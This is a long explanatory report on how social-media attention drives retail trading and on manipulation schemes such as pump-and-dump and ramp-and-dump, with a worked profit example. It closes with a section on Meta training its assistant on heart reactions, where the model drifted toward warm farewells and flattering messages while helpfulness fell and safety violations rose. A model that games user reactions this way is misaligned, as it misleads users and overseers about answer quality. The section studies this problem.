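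Higher attention and more positive sentiment were each associated with more net buying. An increase of one standard deviation in the sentiment shared across the three platforms was associated with a buy-sell imbalance 0.781 percentage points higher. In 10,000 trades that would otherwise be evenly split, that means 5,039 purchases and 4,961 sales. The effect is small, but the corresponding figure for sentiment in traditional news was only 0.137 points. On StockTwits, high attention and positive sentiment together were associated with more net buying than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers did not find this on Twitter or Seeking Alpha.

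Cookson and colleagues controlled for news coverage, company filings, earnings announcements, recent returns and volatility, and earlier posts and trades. These controls deal fairly well with common causes but less well with reverse causality, because they counted posts up to 4 p.m. on the day of the trades. Someone who bought at 10 a.m. and posted about it at 3 p.m. would add to the correlation even though the trade came first. Cookson and colleagues also acknowledge that the posts may only reflect a mood that small investors share, which would drive the trading whether or not anyone read the posts.

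De Giorgi, Hirt and Schuettler (2026), in *From Memes to Markets*, tried to get closer to a causal estimate of how attention on WallStreetBets affects the number of Robinhood users holding each asset. They used double machine learning, a method for separating the effect of one factor from the effects of many others.

An ordinary regression can also control for many variables, but it usually fits a straight line to each one. For instance, it might treat a 10% price jump as bringing in ten times as many posts as a 1% jump. If the real relationship is curved, some of the effect of the price jump is wrongly counted as an effect of the posts. Double machine learning uses flexible prediction models to learn these relationships from the data.

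1. One model predicts how many posts a stock will get on a given day from everything else the researchers know about it, such as recent returns, trading volume and news.
2. A second model uses the same information to predict how the number of holders will change.
3. The researchers subtract each prediction from what actually happened, which leaves the part of each that the other information could not predict.
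4. They check whether stocks with surprisingly many posts also gained surprisingly many holders.

The last step estimates θ in the equation

actual change in holders − predicted change = θ × (actual posts − predicted posts) + noise

Suppose the models predict 200 posts and 1,000 new holders for a stock, and it gets 500 posts and 1,300 new holders. That is 300 more of each than predicted. If the same ratio held across all stocks and days, θ would be 1, or one extra holder for each extra post. Researchers normally fit the models on one part of the data and make the predictions on another, so that a model can't memorise the cases it has to predict.

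De Giorgi and colleagues found that attention to an asset on WallStreetBets increased the number of investors holding it, and that more attention brought a larger increase. An increase means that more investors bought in than sold out entirely. The effect was strongest for obscure small companies and highly visible large ones. It was also stronger when the asset had highly relevant news, was approaching an earnings announcement or appeared on Robinhood's Top Mover list. After comparing their estimates with those from simpler methods, they concluded that the simpler methods risked getting these relationships wrong.

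This is the best evidence that posts themselves lead to buying, but it depends on the prediction models including everything important that affects both posts and holdings. For example, a popular TikTok video about a stock could increase both. If the models had no information about the video, the method would attribute its effect on holdings to Reddit.

GameStop doesn't fit well with the idea that posts lead to net buying. Betzer and Harries found no significant change in the balance between small investors' purchases and sales in the half-hour after a burst of comments. More comments on the previous day were associated with a shift of about two percentage points toward selling. In the average half-hour, small investors were net sellers of the stock by about 1%. Presumably some were cashing in on the rise while others were joining it. This is only one stock in an extraordinary period, and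 the method for identifying retail trades misses some of them. Still, it shows that members of a crowd can trade in both directions even when they post almost entirely about buying.

Warkulat and Pelster's results also fit the search-problem account. That account depends on small investors rarely selling short, so where short selling is easy, attention should increase it as well as buying. On the platform in their study, customers could bet on a fall as easily as on a rise, and the extra trades included short positions.

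### Why attention and sentiment behave differently

The AMF found that the number of posts mattered but their sentiment did not, while Cookson and colleagues found that both mattered. The findings may differ partly because sentiment is much harder to measure from one platform.

A later version of *The Social Signal* (Cookson, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that StockTwits, Twitter and Seeking Alpha largely agreed on which companies got attention, but agreed much less on sentiment. Across companies and days, attention on StockTwits had a correlation of 0.595 with attention on Twitter and 0.398 with attention on Seeking Alpha. The corresponding correlations for sentiment were 0.125 and 0.038, so optimism about a company on one site was a poor guide to sentiment on the others.

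The researchers summarised this with principal component analysis, which finds the single index that captures as much as possible of the variation in several series. The index would capture all of the variation in three identical series and about a third in three unrelated ones. It captured 67% of the variation in attention across the three platforms and 39% of the variation in sentiment, only a little more than for unrelated series.

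People on different sites seem to notice the same companies even when there is no news to explain it. The figure for attention fell only to about 65% when the analysis was repeated without whatever could be predicted from news coverage, company filings and earnings announcements.

The disagreement on sentiment might have arisen because different software classified each platform's posts as positive or negative. To check, Cookson and colleagues compared groups of users within StockTwits, where the same software classified every post. Professionals, novices and users with many followers still paid attention to the same companies but disagreed about them. The correlation between each group's attention and everyone else's was at least 0.82, while for sentiment it was never above 0.17.

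Attention to a company lasts longer than sentiment about it. A company that people discussed heavily one day was very likely to get heavy discussion the next. The day-to-day correlation was about 0.8 for attention and between 0.1 and 0.25 for sentiment. Attention and sentiment are also linked to later returns in opposite directions.

This helps interpret the AMF's result. The number of posts on X about a stock is a reasonable guide to how much people are discussing it everywhere, but the sentiment of those posts mostly reflects the opinions of people on X, and many small investors never see the posts. In the American data, the link between sentiment and net buying was three to four times stronger for StockTwits, where people go specifically to discuss investments, than for Twitter or Seeking Alpha. A French study that measured sentiment on an investor forum might have found an effect.

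Researchers also struggle to classify posts on WallStreetBets, which are full of slang, memes and emojis. Betzer and Harries used the number of comments partly for that reason. A simple scale from negative to positive may also miss emotions that affect trading. Warkulat and Pelster concluded that small investors were more likely to act on emotional reactions to angry and disgusted posts than on analysts' advice. A furious post about hedge funds may count as negative even if it makes readers want to buy.

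Because most attention to a stock is common to all the platforms, a study that measures it on one forum is largely measuring how much people are noticing the stock in general. Someone who floods a single forum with posts raises the count there but not, at first, anywhere else. The effects in these studies may therefore overstate what a faked burst of posts would achieve, unless the burst spreads to other platforms. De Giorgi and colleagues' estimate has the same problem, because some of the apparent effect of WallStreetBets could come from discussion of the same stocks on other sites.

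### Do small investors buy when posts are positive?

American studies mostly find that retail trades follow social-media posts. Hu, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *The Rise of Reddit*, matched WallStreetBets posts from January 2020 to February 2021 with trading in a wide range of American stocks, giving 308,044 observations, each covering one stock on one day. They adapted a standard financial dictionary to the forum by scoring its 1,000 most common words and three favourite emojis as positive, neutral or negative. When posts about a stock were more positive, retail investors leaned more towards buying it the next day. The effect was larger for stocks whose posts drew the most commenters.

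Comparing posts with the next day's trades is better than comparing them with trades from the same day. Hu and colleagues estimated a system of equations in which posts, returns, retail trading and short selling could each depend on the past three days' values of all the others. They then ran Granger tests, which check whether past posts improve a forecast of today's trading beyond what past trading, returns and short selling already provide. Although this is usually called "Granger causality", passing the test shows only that posts help to predict trading, not that they cause it.

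*Wisdom or Whims* (2025) also reports that positive messages on StockTwits were associated with more buying by small investors overall. Optimism based on price charts was strongly associated with aggressive buying by Robinhood users.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reported in *Social media sentiment and retail trading behaviour* (October 2026) that retail investors sold more than they bought when social-media sentiment was positive, and made money on the positions they closed. When opinions diverged, they bought more than they sold, and lost money on the positions they closed. ESMA suggested that investors may be locking in gains too early and missing further gains as the outlook improves.

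Price moves could produce this whole pattern without anyone reading a post. If a stock rises from €50 to €60, its owners are pleased and post about it, and some sell at a profit. If it falls to €40 instead, some people argue that it is a bargain and others that the company is finished. Contrarians buy, and a few disappointed owners sell at a loss. This would match ESMA's findings that positive posts accompany net selling and gains, while divided opinions accompany net buying and losses.

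The AMF found that small investors in France bought when prices fell and sold when they rose. *Market Signals from Social Media* (Cookson, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which covers the American market as a whole, found that investors' sentiment follows past returns, so positive posts tend to come after prices have risen. Studies that control for recent returns should therefore better isolate any separate effect of sentiment. *The Social Signal* and *The Rise of Reddit* both do this and found that positive posts were associated with buying.

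It is also possible that European and American investors really behave differently, or that the investors drawn to WallStreetBets differ from everyone else. Small investors' trading in GameStop leaned further towards buying after the stock had risen over the previous half-hour, whereas French investors tended to sell CAC 40 stocks that had risen. People chasing a fast-moving speculative stock probably react to good news differently from people who own shares in a large French bank. Small investors probably don't respond to positive posts in the same way across countries and kinds of stock.

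### Outages and other natural experiments

A forum outage would be the cleanest test of whether posts cause trades. Suppose WallStreetBets went down for several hours while every broker stayed open. If trading fell in the stocks its users had been discussing, but not in similar stocks they had ignored, neither news nor reverse causality could easily explain the drop.

Researchers in this area have relied on outages at brokers. When Robinhood went down in 2020, trading on the app stopped but posting continued. *An Explainable Market Integrity Monitoring System with Multi-Source Attention Signals* (2026) describes a similar 2022 study by Eaton and colleagues, which found that shutting small investors out of the market made high-attention stocks less volatile. This is evidence that their trading moves the prices of those stocks, but it doesn't show what made them trade. Researchers could, however,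 use a broker outage to test for reverse causality. If people post because they have just traded, posts about the stocks that Robinhood users favour should fall while the app is down, excluding complaints about the outage.

Ren, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Investor-Driven Information Diffusion on Excess Comovement*, used the launch of two stock-forum apps. StockTwits released its mobile app in October 2010, and Eastmoney, which runs China's largest stock forum, released one in November 2012. Both apps made posting easier without changing the companies under discussion. They tracked people who were active in the forums for two different stocks, and measured how much the two stocks' prices moved together beyond what common economic factors explained. The link between forum activity and these shared price moves became stronger after the apps launched. The moves seem to have happened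 because investors traded the two stocks in similar ways, as the stocks' buy-sell imbalances also tended to move together.

Ren and colleagues' design has two weaknesses for this question. First, each app reached the users of every stock's forum at the same time, so other changes around then could have contributed, including the spread of smartphones, which made trading easier as well as posting. The American data also begin in 2010, the year of the StockTwits launch, so they cover little time before it. Second, the outcome is whether two stocks' imbalances move together, which can happen when investors are buying both or selling both, so it doesn't measure net buying.

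Cookson and colleagues made a sharper comparison using a change at StockTwits. On May 8, 2019, the site raised its message limit from 140 characters to 1,000, while Twitter and Seeking Alpha made no change. Sentiment became a better predictor of the next day's returns on StockTwits but not on the other two sites, and the improvement came from the longer messages. This is good evidence that a platform's design affects how informative its posts are, but it doesn't show whether people traded because of them.

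The evidence on posts is therefore weaker than the evidence on Robinhood's list of top movers. Because that list affects what people buy, it is more plausible that posts can too. But the list appears in the same app as the "buy" button, so it may have much more influence than a post on another site.

### Who reacts, and how strongly

Younger and less experienced investors show the strongest link between posts and trading. In the AMF's data, investors who were under 35 or used neo-brokers (low-cost brokers that operate mainly through apps) responded most. Sometimes only they traded more when posts increased. When everyone traded more, their increase was twice as large as other investors'. They also responded less than others to prices and company announcements. Customers of traditional banks responded least to social media.

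Eliner and Kobilov found a similar profile among the customers who traded most heavily in stocks that WallStreetBets was discussing. These customers were younger than average, more often male, and had less experience and education in trading. Betzer and Harries cite earlier work by Ammann and Schaub, which found that among investors who follow other traders online, mainly the unsophisticated ones traded after comments appeared.

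None of this shows that a given post influences a 25-year-old more than a 60-year-old, because the 25-year-old probably sees more posts. In an OECD survey for the AMF, 41% of French people aged 18 to 24 said they got information about investing from social media. Whether younger investors see more posts or are more influenced by each one hardly matters to a promoter, who can reach them more easily either way, but it would matter to a regulator deciding whether to warn people about posts or limit how many they see.

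The effects on trading volume are larger and more consistent than the effects on direction. The most discussed fifth of stocks had almost four times as much trading, though much of the difference must come from news and price moves that also got people talking. GameStop trading rose 17% after comments had nearly quadrupled. The 0.781-point change in net buying is tiny beside the 48-point gap that Barber and Odean found between the quietest and busiest stocks at the large discount brokerage. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first is for a typical swing in sentiment and the second compares extremes of trading volume, but a promoter should not expect an ordinary increase in enthusiasm on a forum to change the balance between buyers and sellers much.

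The size of the effect can also change quickly. Many new users joined StockTwits in 2020, and after the GameStop episode in January 2021, small investors became less likely to trade in line with the sentiment of posts. A promoter who relied on the earlier relationship would have overestimated how much positive posts could increase buying.

Social-media posts probably cause some retail trading, especially among young investors who use trading apps. On platforms like Robinhood, where most of these investors don't sell short, the extra trading tends to be net buying. On platforms that make short selling easy, more posts attract short sellers as well as buyers. Among French investors in large companies, posts seem to affect how much people trade, while price moves have more influence on whether they buy or sell.

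## Returns after attention-driven buying and the profit in manufactured attention

Small investors who buy a stock because people are posting about it should do well if the posters have spotted a company worth more than its share price. If the posts only make the stock conspicuous, these investors should do no better than anyone else, and they should do worse if their own buying has pushed the price too high. Returns after the purchase help to distinguish these cases and indicate how much someone could earn by predicting or causing the buying.

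### Does attention carry information about value?

Eliner and Kobilov found that trades in stocks WallStreetBets was discussing unusually heavily returned 1.6% to 2.8% less than other stock trades opened on the same day. Investors who made a larger share of their trades in such stocks also earned less on their whole portfolios. However, these investors also did worse than others in cryptocurrencies, foreign exchange and commodities, so the portfolio result may partly reflect differences between investors. The trade-level result is more convincing because it compares each investor's trades in discussed stocks with the same investor's other trades.

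Timing made a large difference to returns. Trades opened at least five days before the peak of discussion did better than other trades, and the losses were concentrated in trades opened within about a day of the peak, when trading was also heaviest. The stocks rose on the day of heavy discussion, lost the whole gain the next day and then continued to fall. Ordinary investors can't use this pattern as a strategy because, unlike a promoter who plans to start the discussion, they don't know which stock a forum will be discussing in five days.

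According to Elon University, Chacon, Morillon and Wang collected 221,255 buy and sell recommendations made on WallStreetBets between 2012 and early 2021, and used them to build portfolios that an ordinary user of the forum could have copied. Trading volume rose after the recommendations, but the portfolios earned no profit after adjusting for risk, whether they held the stocks for a day or a year. This result is milder than Eliner and Kobilov's. Unlike a mechanical follower, who buys every recommended stock, real customers chose when to buy, often used borrowed money and tended to hold on to stocks that had fallen.

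ESMA's *Social media sentiment* (2024) examined the share prices of 580 companies in the STOXX 600, an index of European shares, from January 2019 to June 2023. It gave each company a daily sentiment score between −1 and +1, calculated as positive posts minus negative posts, divided by all posts. For most stocks, a score one point higher was associated with a return, relative to the index, about 0.2 percentage points higher on the same day and 0.1 points higher on the next. From the second day on, there was no reliable link. For the 10% of stocks with the most mentions, the same-day difference was about 0.9 points.

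ESMA concluded that prices overreact for no more than about a day. Its figures show that the effect ends quickly but don't clearly show an overreaction. If prices had risen too far and then fallen back, positive posts would predict lower returns a few days later. ESMA found only a faint sign of this, five days later and in the most-mentioned stocks. A lasting 0.3% rise is equally consistent with posts containing a little real information that the market absorbs within a day. Rising prices could also prompt positive posts, which would explain the same-day link.

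Some posts seem informative. *Wisdom or Whims* used language models to sort 96 million StockTwits posts by the kind of reasoning in them. About 31% mentioned an investment strategy. Of those, 44% discussed fundamentals, such as a company's earnings, and 29% used technical analysis, which looks for patterns in past prices. Stocks with the most bullish fundamental posts beat those with the most bearish by 0.026% the next day, and the gain did not later reverse, as it probably would have if the posts had only attracted buyers. Stocks with the most bullish technical posts instead trailed those with the most bearish by 0.032%. These differences are tiny, and trading costs could easily wipe out the gain for anyone trading on them every day.

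Informative posts also seem to become harder to find as a forum grows. *Place Your Bets?* studied the long research reports that WallStreetBets users call "due diligence". Before the GameStop episode, the reports' recommendations predicted returns and news about companies' cash flows. Afterwards they did not predict returns. Many more reports concerned attention-grabbing stocks or ways for a crowd to push up a price, and the decline in quality was concentrated in those reports. *Wisdom or Whims* found a similar decline on StockTwits after GameStop, largest for technical posts. *Wisdom of the Crowds or Ignorance of the Masses?* (2023) grouped the assets on WallStreetBets by whether people discussed them together and whether they interested the same users. Posts about assets in large groups tended to predict prices wrongly, while posts in small niche groups did better.

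Upvotes might help identify better posts. In *When the crowd speaks*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper, Wagner and Metzler built a daily sentiment index from more than eight million Reddit posts, giving more weight to posts with more upvotes and comments. When the index for WallStreetBets rose by one point, the S&P 500 was about 0.02 standard deviations higher the next day, after allowing for earlier prices and volatility. The link was more than three times as strong when the market was falling.

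However, readers can upvote a post days after it appears, when they already know what the price did, so an index weighted by votes could look better at predicting prices than it was. Wagner and Metzler repeated the test without the weights and the result held. This largely rules out the problem, but it also suggests that the votes weren't what made the index useful. It is also unclear whether the index measures information about value. Wagner and Metzler think small investors act on the mood and move prices briefly, although they found no effect on total trading volume.

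The strongest argument for attention relies on the minority of posts that discuss companies' businesses, with each kind examined separately. A count of all posts mixes these with everything else, and people who bought when the count was highest earned poor returns.

### How predictable buying becomes someone else's profit

If small investors reliably buy a stock the day after it catches their attention, someone else can buy it first and sell it to them. *Predictable behavior, profits, and attention* (Seasholes and Wu, 2007) documents traders doing this on the Shanghai Stock Exchange between January 2001 and July 2003.

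The exchange did not let most stocks rise or fall more than 10% in a day, or 5% for certain troubled companies. When a stock reached its upper limit, people could keep trading it that day, but not at a higher price. Television programmes discussed these stocks after the market closed, so the event happened on one day and investors responded to the publicity on the next. Seasholes and Wu collected every trade in the affected stocks on both days, covering 2,442 events and about 6.5 million accounts, and could see who had bought from whom.

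Individual investors were net sellers on the day a stock reached its limit, with an imbalance of −8.6% by value, and net buyers the next day, at +2.5%. In records from the city of Ningbo, 66% of purchases on that next day were the account's first purchase of the stock, compared with 48% normally.

The response also depended on how many stocks were competing for attention. The table shows the day after the event for individual investors and the day of the event for a group Seasholes and Wu called smart traders.

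| Stocks reaching the limit on the same day | Individuals' imbalance the next day | First-time purchases the next day | Smart traders' net buying per event (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | +6.2% | 73% | 9.1 |
| 6 to 10 | +4.6% | 68% | 9.3 |
| 11 to 20 | +3.9% | 65% | 5.9 |
| 21 to 100 | +1.6% | 62% | 3.7 |
| More than 100 | −0.8% | 61% | 0.8 |

The table is some of the best evidence that attention works by narrowing an investor's search. Every stock in it had just made a dramatic gain, but the gain attracted net buying only when few other stocks had done the same. The bottom row is the weakest part of the comparison because it comes from only three days, when much of the market was surging.

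Seasholes and Wu learned about the smart traders from a Chinese periodical that described a group in Ningbo. They first identified ten accounts that bought stocks at the upper limit and sold them the next day. These accounts placed 58% of their buy orders within five minutes of a stock first reaching its limit. Seasholes and Wu then searched the whole market for accounts that had done the same at least five times and had put at least 100,000 yuan into an overnight trade. They found 7,878 accounts, and the busiest 173 did half the trading.

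The smart traders earned an average of 1.16% overnight, or 0.71% after costs. They lost money on about a quarter of event days. They invested more in the events that later drew the most buying from individuals, so they seem to have been good at judging which stocks would attract attention.

Their profit came from two groups. Individuals who sold on the day of the event missed a further gain of 1.46% by the next day. Those who bought on the next day lost 0.88% over the following five trading days, as the price fell back. Attention-driven buying explains only the second loss. The first arose because the exchange's price limit held the price down for a day while many owners were eager to take a profit. The same strategy would probably earn less in a market without price limits.

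The smart traders did not have to deceive anyone. The price rises were public, the television coverage was accurate, and the buyers acted freely. In this respect, the strategy is more like a model learning what users reward than like feedback poisoning.

Some traders create the attention-grabbing event themselves. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* describes research that used account records from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange to study speculators who push a stock up to its daily price limit and sell it the next day. They can also join a rise that real news has already started, which makes it hard for a regulator to tell a manipulator from a quick trader.

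### Attention created on purpose

Paid articles are the most direct way to manufacture attention. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought civil fraud charges against 27 companies and individuals over stock promotion on investing sites such as Seeking Alpha. Kiplinger's *Beware Fake Stock News* reported that, according to the SEC, public companies paid writers through intermediaries for favourable articles. More than 250 of the articles falsely stated that the company had not paid the writer.

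*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* compared fake articles on Seeking Alpha with legitimate ones, using the SEC's crackdown on stock promotion in April 2017. The fake articles attracted significantly more attention. Commenters showed no sign of being able to identify the fake ones, and the site's editors did only modestly better.

Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023), in *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, studied an undercover SEC investigation and found that fraudulent articles increased retail trading and share prices. After the SEC announced the fraud, small investors traded less in response to all news on the affected platforms, including honest news. For small companies, trading volume fell by 23.5%. Faking a signal can therefore do harm beyond the people it fools, because others start to discount real signals.

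A paid article makes readers notice the company and gives them reasons, often false ones, to think the shares are cheap. Either effect could cause the price rise. Companies that pay for articles may be promoting their shares in other ways at the same time.

Product advertising separates the two somewhat better, since a shampoo advertisement contains no argument about the manufacturer's shares. Lou (2014), in *Attracting Investor Attention through Advertising*, used American company accounts from 1974 to 2010 to rank companies each year by how much they had increased their advertising. Shares in the top tenth beat those in the bottom tenth by 12.85% that year, then trailed them by 6.96% and 9.84% in the next two. Small investors' buying rose along with the advertising.

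A company that is doing well can afford more advertising, so the first-year gain alone doesn't show that advertising raised the stock price. The later losses are stronger evidence, as is the fact that the pattern was stronger among companies that sell consumer products, those with more retail trading, and those whose brands sound like the company's name. An advertisement for a brand with a different name is less likely to remind investors of the stock.

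Lou then asked whether managers use this effect when they want to sell their own shares. Compared with years not adjacent to such sales, advertising was:

- 5.3% higher in the year before senior managers sold
- 5.9% higher in the year they sold
- 5.1% lower in the year after.

At the average company, which spent $42 million a year on advertising, the two increases add up to nearly $5 million.

The managers might have sold because advertising that the company had planned anyway pushed up the share price. Lou tested this with restricted shares, which managers receive as pay but can't sell until a date usually fixed years earlier, before the current advertising was planned. Managers tend to sell when these shares become available. Companies still advertised about 5.8% more in years when these dates led managers to sell.

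Two other results support the idea that managers were raising the share price on purpose. Sales by finance and technology chiefs, who have little control over advertising, showed no such pattern. And in years when senior managers sold, extra advertising had no detectable link with later growth in product sales, as one would expect if the advertising was aimed partly at investors. None of this directly shows what any manager intended, but together the tests make coincidence unlikely.

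The cleanest experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of Cryptocurrency Market Dynamics* (Krafft, Della Penna and Pentland, 2018), used bots that traded on the online cryptocurrency exchange Cryptsy without sending any messages. Each bot watched one of 217 markets in altcoins, the smaller alternatives to Bitcoin, and bought or sold a tiny amount at random moments. The bots made hundreds of thousands of trades over six months. The researchers compared what happened after these purchases and sales with what happened after control trials.

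Because the bots traded at random, neither common news nor reverse causality could explain a link between their trades and the ones that followed. The bots' trades were also far too small to reveal much about a coin's value. Other traders still responded to them, and Krafft and colleagues concluded that these traders were susceptible to peer influence. They added that the exchange's design might have made the problem worse.

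This experiment establishes cause more firmly than any of the studies of posts, but in an unusual setting. Trading in an obscure altcoin may be so thin that one small purchase stands out. The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of imitation from that of attention, though a market manipulator could exploit either.

### Pump-and-dump and ramp-and-dump schemes

ESMA describes a pump and dump as boosting a stock's price with fake recommendations. The person behind it already owns the stock and profits from the excitement. The scheme works only if enough people believe the recommendations and buy.

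A ramp and dump relies more on trading. The organisers quietly acquire most of the available shares in a small company, often through many accounts. They then drive up the price by trading, sometimes with one another, which is cheap because so few shares remain in other hands. They look for victims only after the price has risen, for example through social-media advertisements that lead to private chat groups presented as investment clubs. Someone in the group, perhaps pretending to be a well-known financial adviser, tells members when to buy. The organisers sell to them, and the price collapses.

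Suppose a company has ten million tradable shares, and the organisers buy eight million of them at an average of $1 each, for $8 million. They push the price up to $5, then sell half their holding to the group's members at an average of $4, which brings in $16 million. Even if their other four million shares become worthless, they have doubled their money.

The rising price also manufactures attention. A member who checks the adviser's claim will find a chart of real trades showing that people who followed earlier tips made money. A large enough jump can also put a stock on a list of the day's biggest movers, where people outside the scheme will see it. Robinhood left companies worth less than $300 million off its list, which would have kept the smallest targets from getting that exposure.

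Promoters can save effort by acting when people are already paying attention to a company. Research on 125,475 articles from sites such as Seeking Alpha, described in a University of Colorado report (2025), found that writers of fake articles publish more of them in the days before a company announces its quarterly results. Interest in the company is high then, and nobody outside it yet knows the figures.

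### What pulls prices back

A promoter's profit depends on selling before the price falls, so the faster other traders correct the price, the less time the promoter has to sell. Short sellers have the most direct incentive to correct it. They traded heavily in the stocks that Robinhood users rushed into, and those stocks then lost an average of 4.7% relative to the market over 20 trading days.

Short selling is possible only where it is legal and someone will lend the shares. It was banned in Shanghai when Seasholes and Wu studied the market. In a ramp and dump, the organisers hold most of the shares and have no reason to lend them to anyone betting against the scheme.

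Short sellers can also lose money by being right too early. Someone who sells a borrowed share at $20 and buys it back at $5 makes $15. If the price goes to $100 first, they are down $80, and their broker or the share's lender may force them to buy it back at that price. Their purchase pushes the price up further, which puts pressure on other short sellers to buy. This is a short squeeze, and many WallStreetBets users were trying to cause one in GameStop. A large and determined crowd can therefore turn short sellers, who would normally help correct an inflated price, into extra buyers.

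Existing owners can also bring a price down by selling when they think it is too high. The managers in Lou's study were well placed to do this, and they did sell, but apparently after helping to raise the price. Skilled outsiders may not do much to lower the price either. If they expect a crowd of buyers tomorrow, they can profit by buying today. The Shanghai smart traders were heavy net buyers on the day a stock reached its limit and became net sellers only when the crowd arrived. Eliner and Kobilov's results fit a theoretical model by the economist Lasse Pedersen, in which short-term investors who understand social media activity profit by joining a bubble early and leaving before it bursts.

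People who lose money have less to spend on the next fashionable stock, and some will learn to be wary. But the customers in Eliner and Kobilov's study showed the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning stocks and hold losing ones, more strongly in heavily discussed stocks. On WallStreetBets, holding on through a fall is a point of pride, known as having "diamond hands". Many buyers therefore put off selling at a loss and take longer to learn from it. New investors who have not yet lost anything can also replace those who give up.

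Reputation is another possible check, since readers should stop believing a writer whose tips keep failing. It works poorly where people post under pseudonyms, because a discredited promoter can open a new account. Kogan and colleagues found that public exposure of fraudulent articles made readers more cautious about both fraudulent and honest ones.

Reliable news does more to limit manipulation. According to the University of Colorado, fake articles about a company lose their effect once it publishes its actual results. Large companies report every quarter and have many analysts watching them in between. Small companies have few analysts, and Lou found that advertising affected share prices more where fewer analysts followed the company. Most altcoins have no earnings to report, so a trader who thinks one is overpriced can't count on a set date when the rest of the market will find out.

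## How user reactions become a training reward

When attention inflates a share price, the company's published results can bring the price back down. There is no comparable published measure of the true quality of a chatbot's answers, so if users reward bad answers, the next version of the model can learn to produce them unless something else in training corrects the mistake. The risk depends on which reactions a developer records, how it treats users who don't react, and how much weight it gives the reactions. Meta and several makers of coding assistants have described how they handled these choices in products in daily use.

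### The signals developers record

Some reactions are deliberate ratings, such as a thumbs-up. Others are by-products of using the system, such as sending another message or keeping a suggested line of code. By-products are more common, but people send messages and keep code for many reasons.

| Signal | What the developer records | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart or thumbs-up | The user taps a positive reaction | A friendly farewell |
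| Thumbs-down | The user taps a negative reaction | Annoyance at a justified refusal |
| Continued conversation | The user replies within, say, ten minutes | A bad answer that needs correcting |
| Next message | Praise, complaints or corrections | Praise for help with something harmful |
| Return visit | The user is active again a week later | Habits that have little to do with any one answer |
| Accepted code | The programmer accepts a suggestion | A suggestion too short to be worth rejecting |
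| Retained code | The accepted code is still there later | A quick fix that the programmer means to replace |
| Public engagement | Likes, replies and reposts | A large following, or an argument in the replies |

Han and colleagues trained Meta's AI assistant on heart reactions, which Meta calls "Love" reactions. They wanted a signal that was common enough to use, easy to interpret and related to lasting satisfaction. They compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. A rate of heart reactions ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% higher odds for the same difference in thumbs-up reactions. A thumbs-down rate ten points higher was associated with 7% lower odds. If 30% of users would normally stay, 8% higher odds means about 31.6% would.

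That suggests hearts are a meaningful signal, but it is weak evidence that training for hearts will keep users, because people who already like the assistant may both leave hearts and come back. Hearts are also so rare that a ten-point rise would be enormous. The largest gain that Han and colleagues later achieved was 0.028 points. If they measured hearts per message, and if hearts caused people to stay, that gain would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

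### Predicting a heart

Users of Meta's assistant can leave a heart on a message by pressing and holding it and picking the symbol. They did this for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues labelled each of those messages 1 and every other message 0. They assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest request, the assistant's answer and the label. A classifier trained on the raw mix could be right about 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart, so they over-represented the hearted messages to make up 10% of the examples.

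The classifier, built on a small version of Meta's Llama 3 language model, outputs a probability *p* that a message received a heart. Training adjusts it to reduce a quantity called binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here *y* is the label. For a hearted message, only the first term counts, so a prediction of 10% gives a loss of 2.30 and a prediction of 50% gives 0.69. For a message without a heart, only the second term counts, and the same predictions give losses of 0.11 and 0.69. Over many examples, the classifier minimizes its average loss by predicting how often each kind of message gets a heart. The training data contained a hundred times the usual share of hearts, so the classifier's probabilities are too high for real traffic, but messages with higher scores should still get more hearts. On later conversations, when one message had a heart and another did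 not, the classifier scored the hearted one higher about 85% of the time.

The label 0 covers people who disliked an answer and people who liked it but didn't react. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates the two by treating an observed reaction as the joint result of the user's preference and the user's decision to give feedback. If only people who like an answer leave a heart, then

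P(heart) = P(user likes the answer) × P(user reacts, given that they like it)

Suppose 90% of users like a correct explanation of a tax form, and 0.1% of those leave a heart. Half of users like a warm farewell, and 0.4% of those leave a heart. The explanation gets 9 hearts per 10,000 views, and the farewell gets 20. A classifier that predicted hearts perfectly would score the farewell more than twice as high, although far more people liked the explanation. Anything that prompts people to react can therefore raise the reward without improving the answer.

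Something similar seems to have happened in Meta's data. Hearts were more common in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, and people often left one at the end of a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The finished classifier gave high scores to warm, encouraging messages and farewells. It was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, even though people also left hearts on answers they thought were correct. It also sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, because few people react warmly to a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward instead.

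Hearts also differ from ordinary ratings because they come from separate conversations. A paid rater usually compares two answers to the same question, so the difference in rating comes from the answers. A heart could be a response to the answer, the topic or something earlier in the conversation. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters with a public dataset of paired answers. They discarded one answer from each pair, trained a classifier on the rest, and found that it was only 3% less accurate at picking the better answer. However, raters had judged every answer in that dataset, so a 0 meant that someone preferred the alternative. The test shows that a classifier can learn without pairs, but not that treating silence as a 0 is harmless.

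### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model. Training reinforced the highest-scoring of four answers to each prompt, with a penalty for drifting from the starting point. The overall objective was in effect

0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + w × predicted hearts

with each part measured on its own set of prompts. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from paid annotators' judgements. The only difference between the three versions was *w*, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Han and colleagues then randomly assigned users of the live product to one of the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

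| | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts from live users, relative to w = 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

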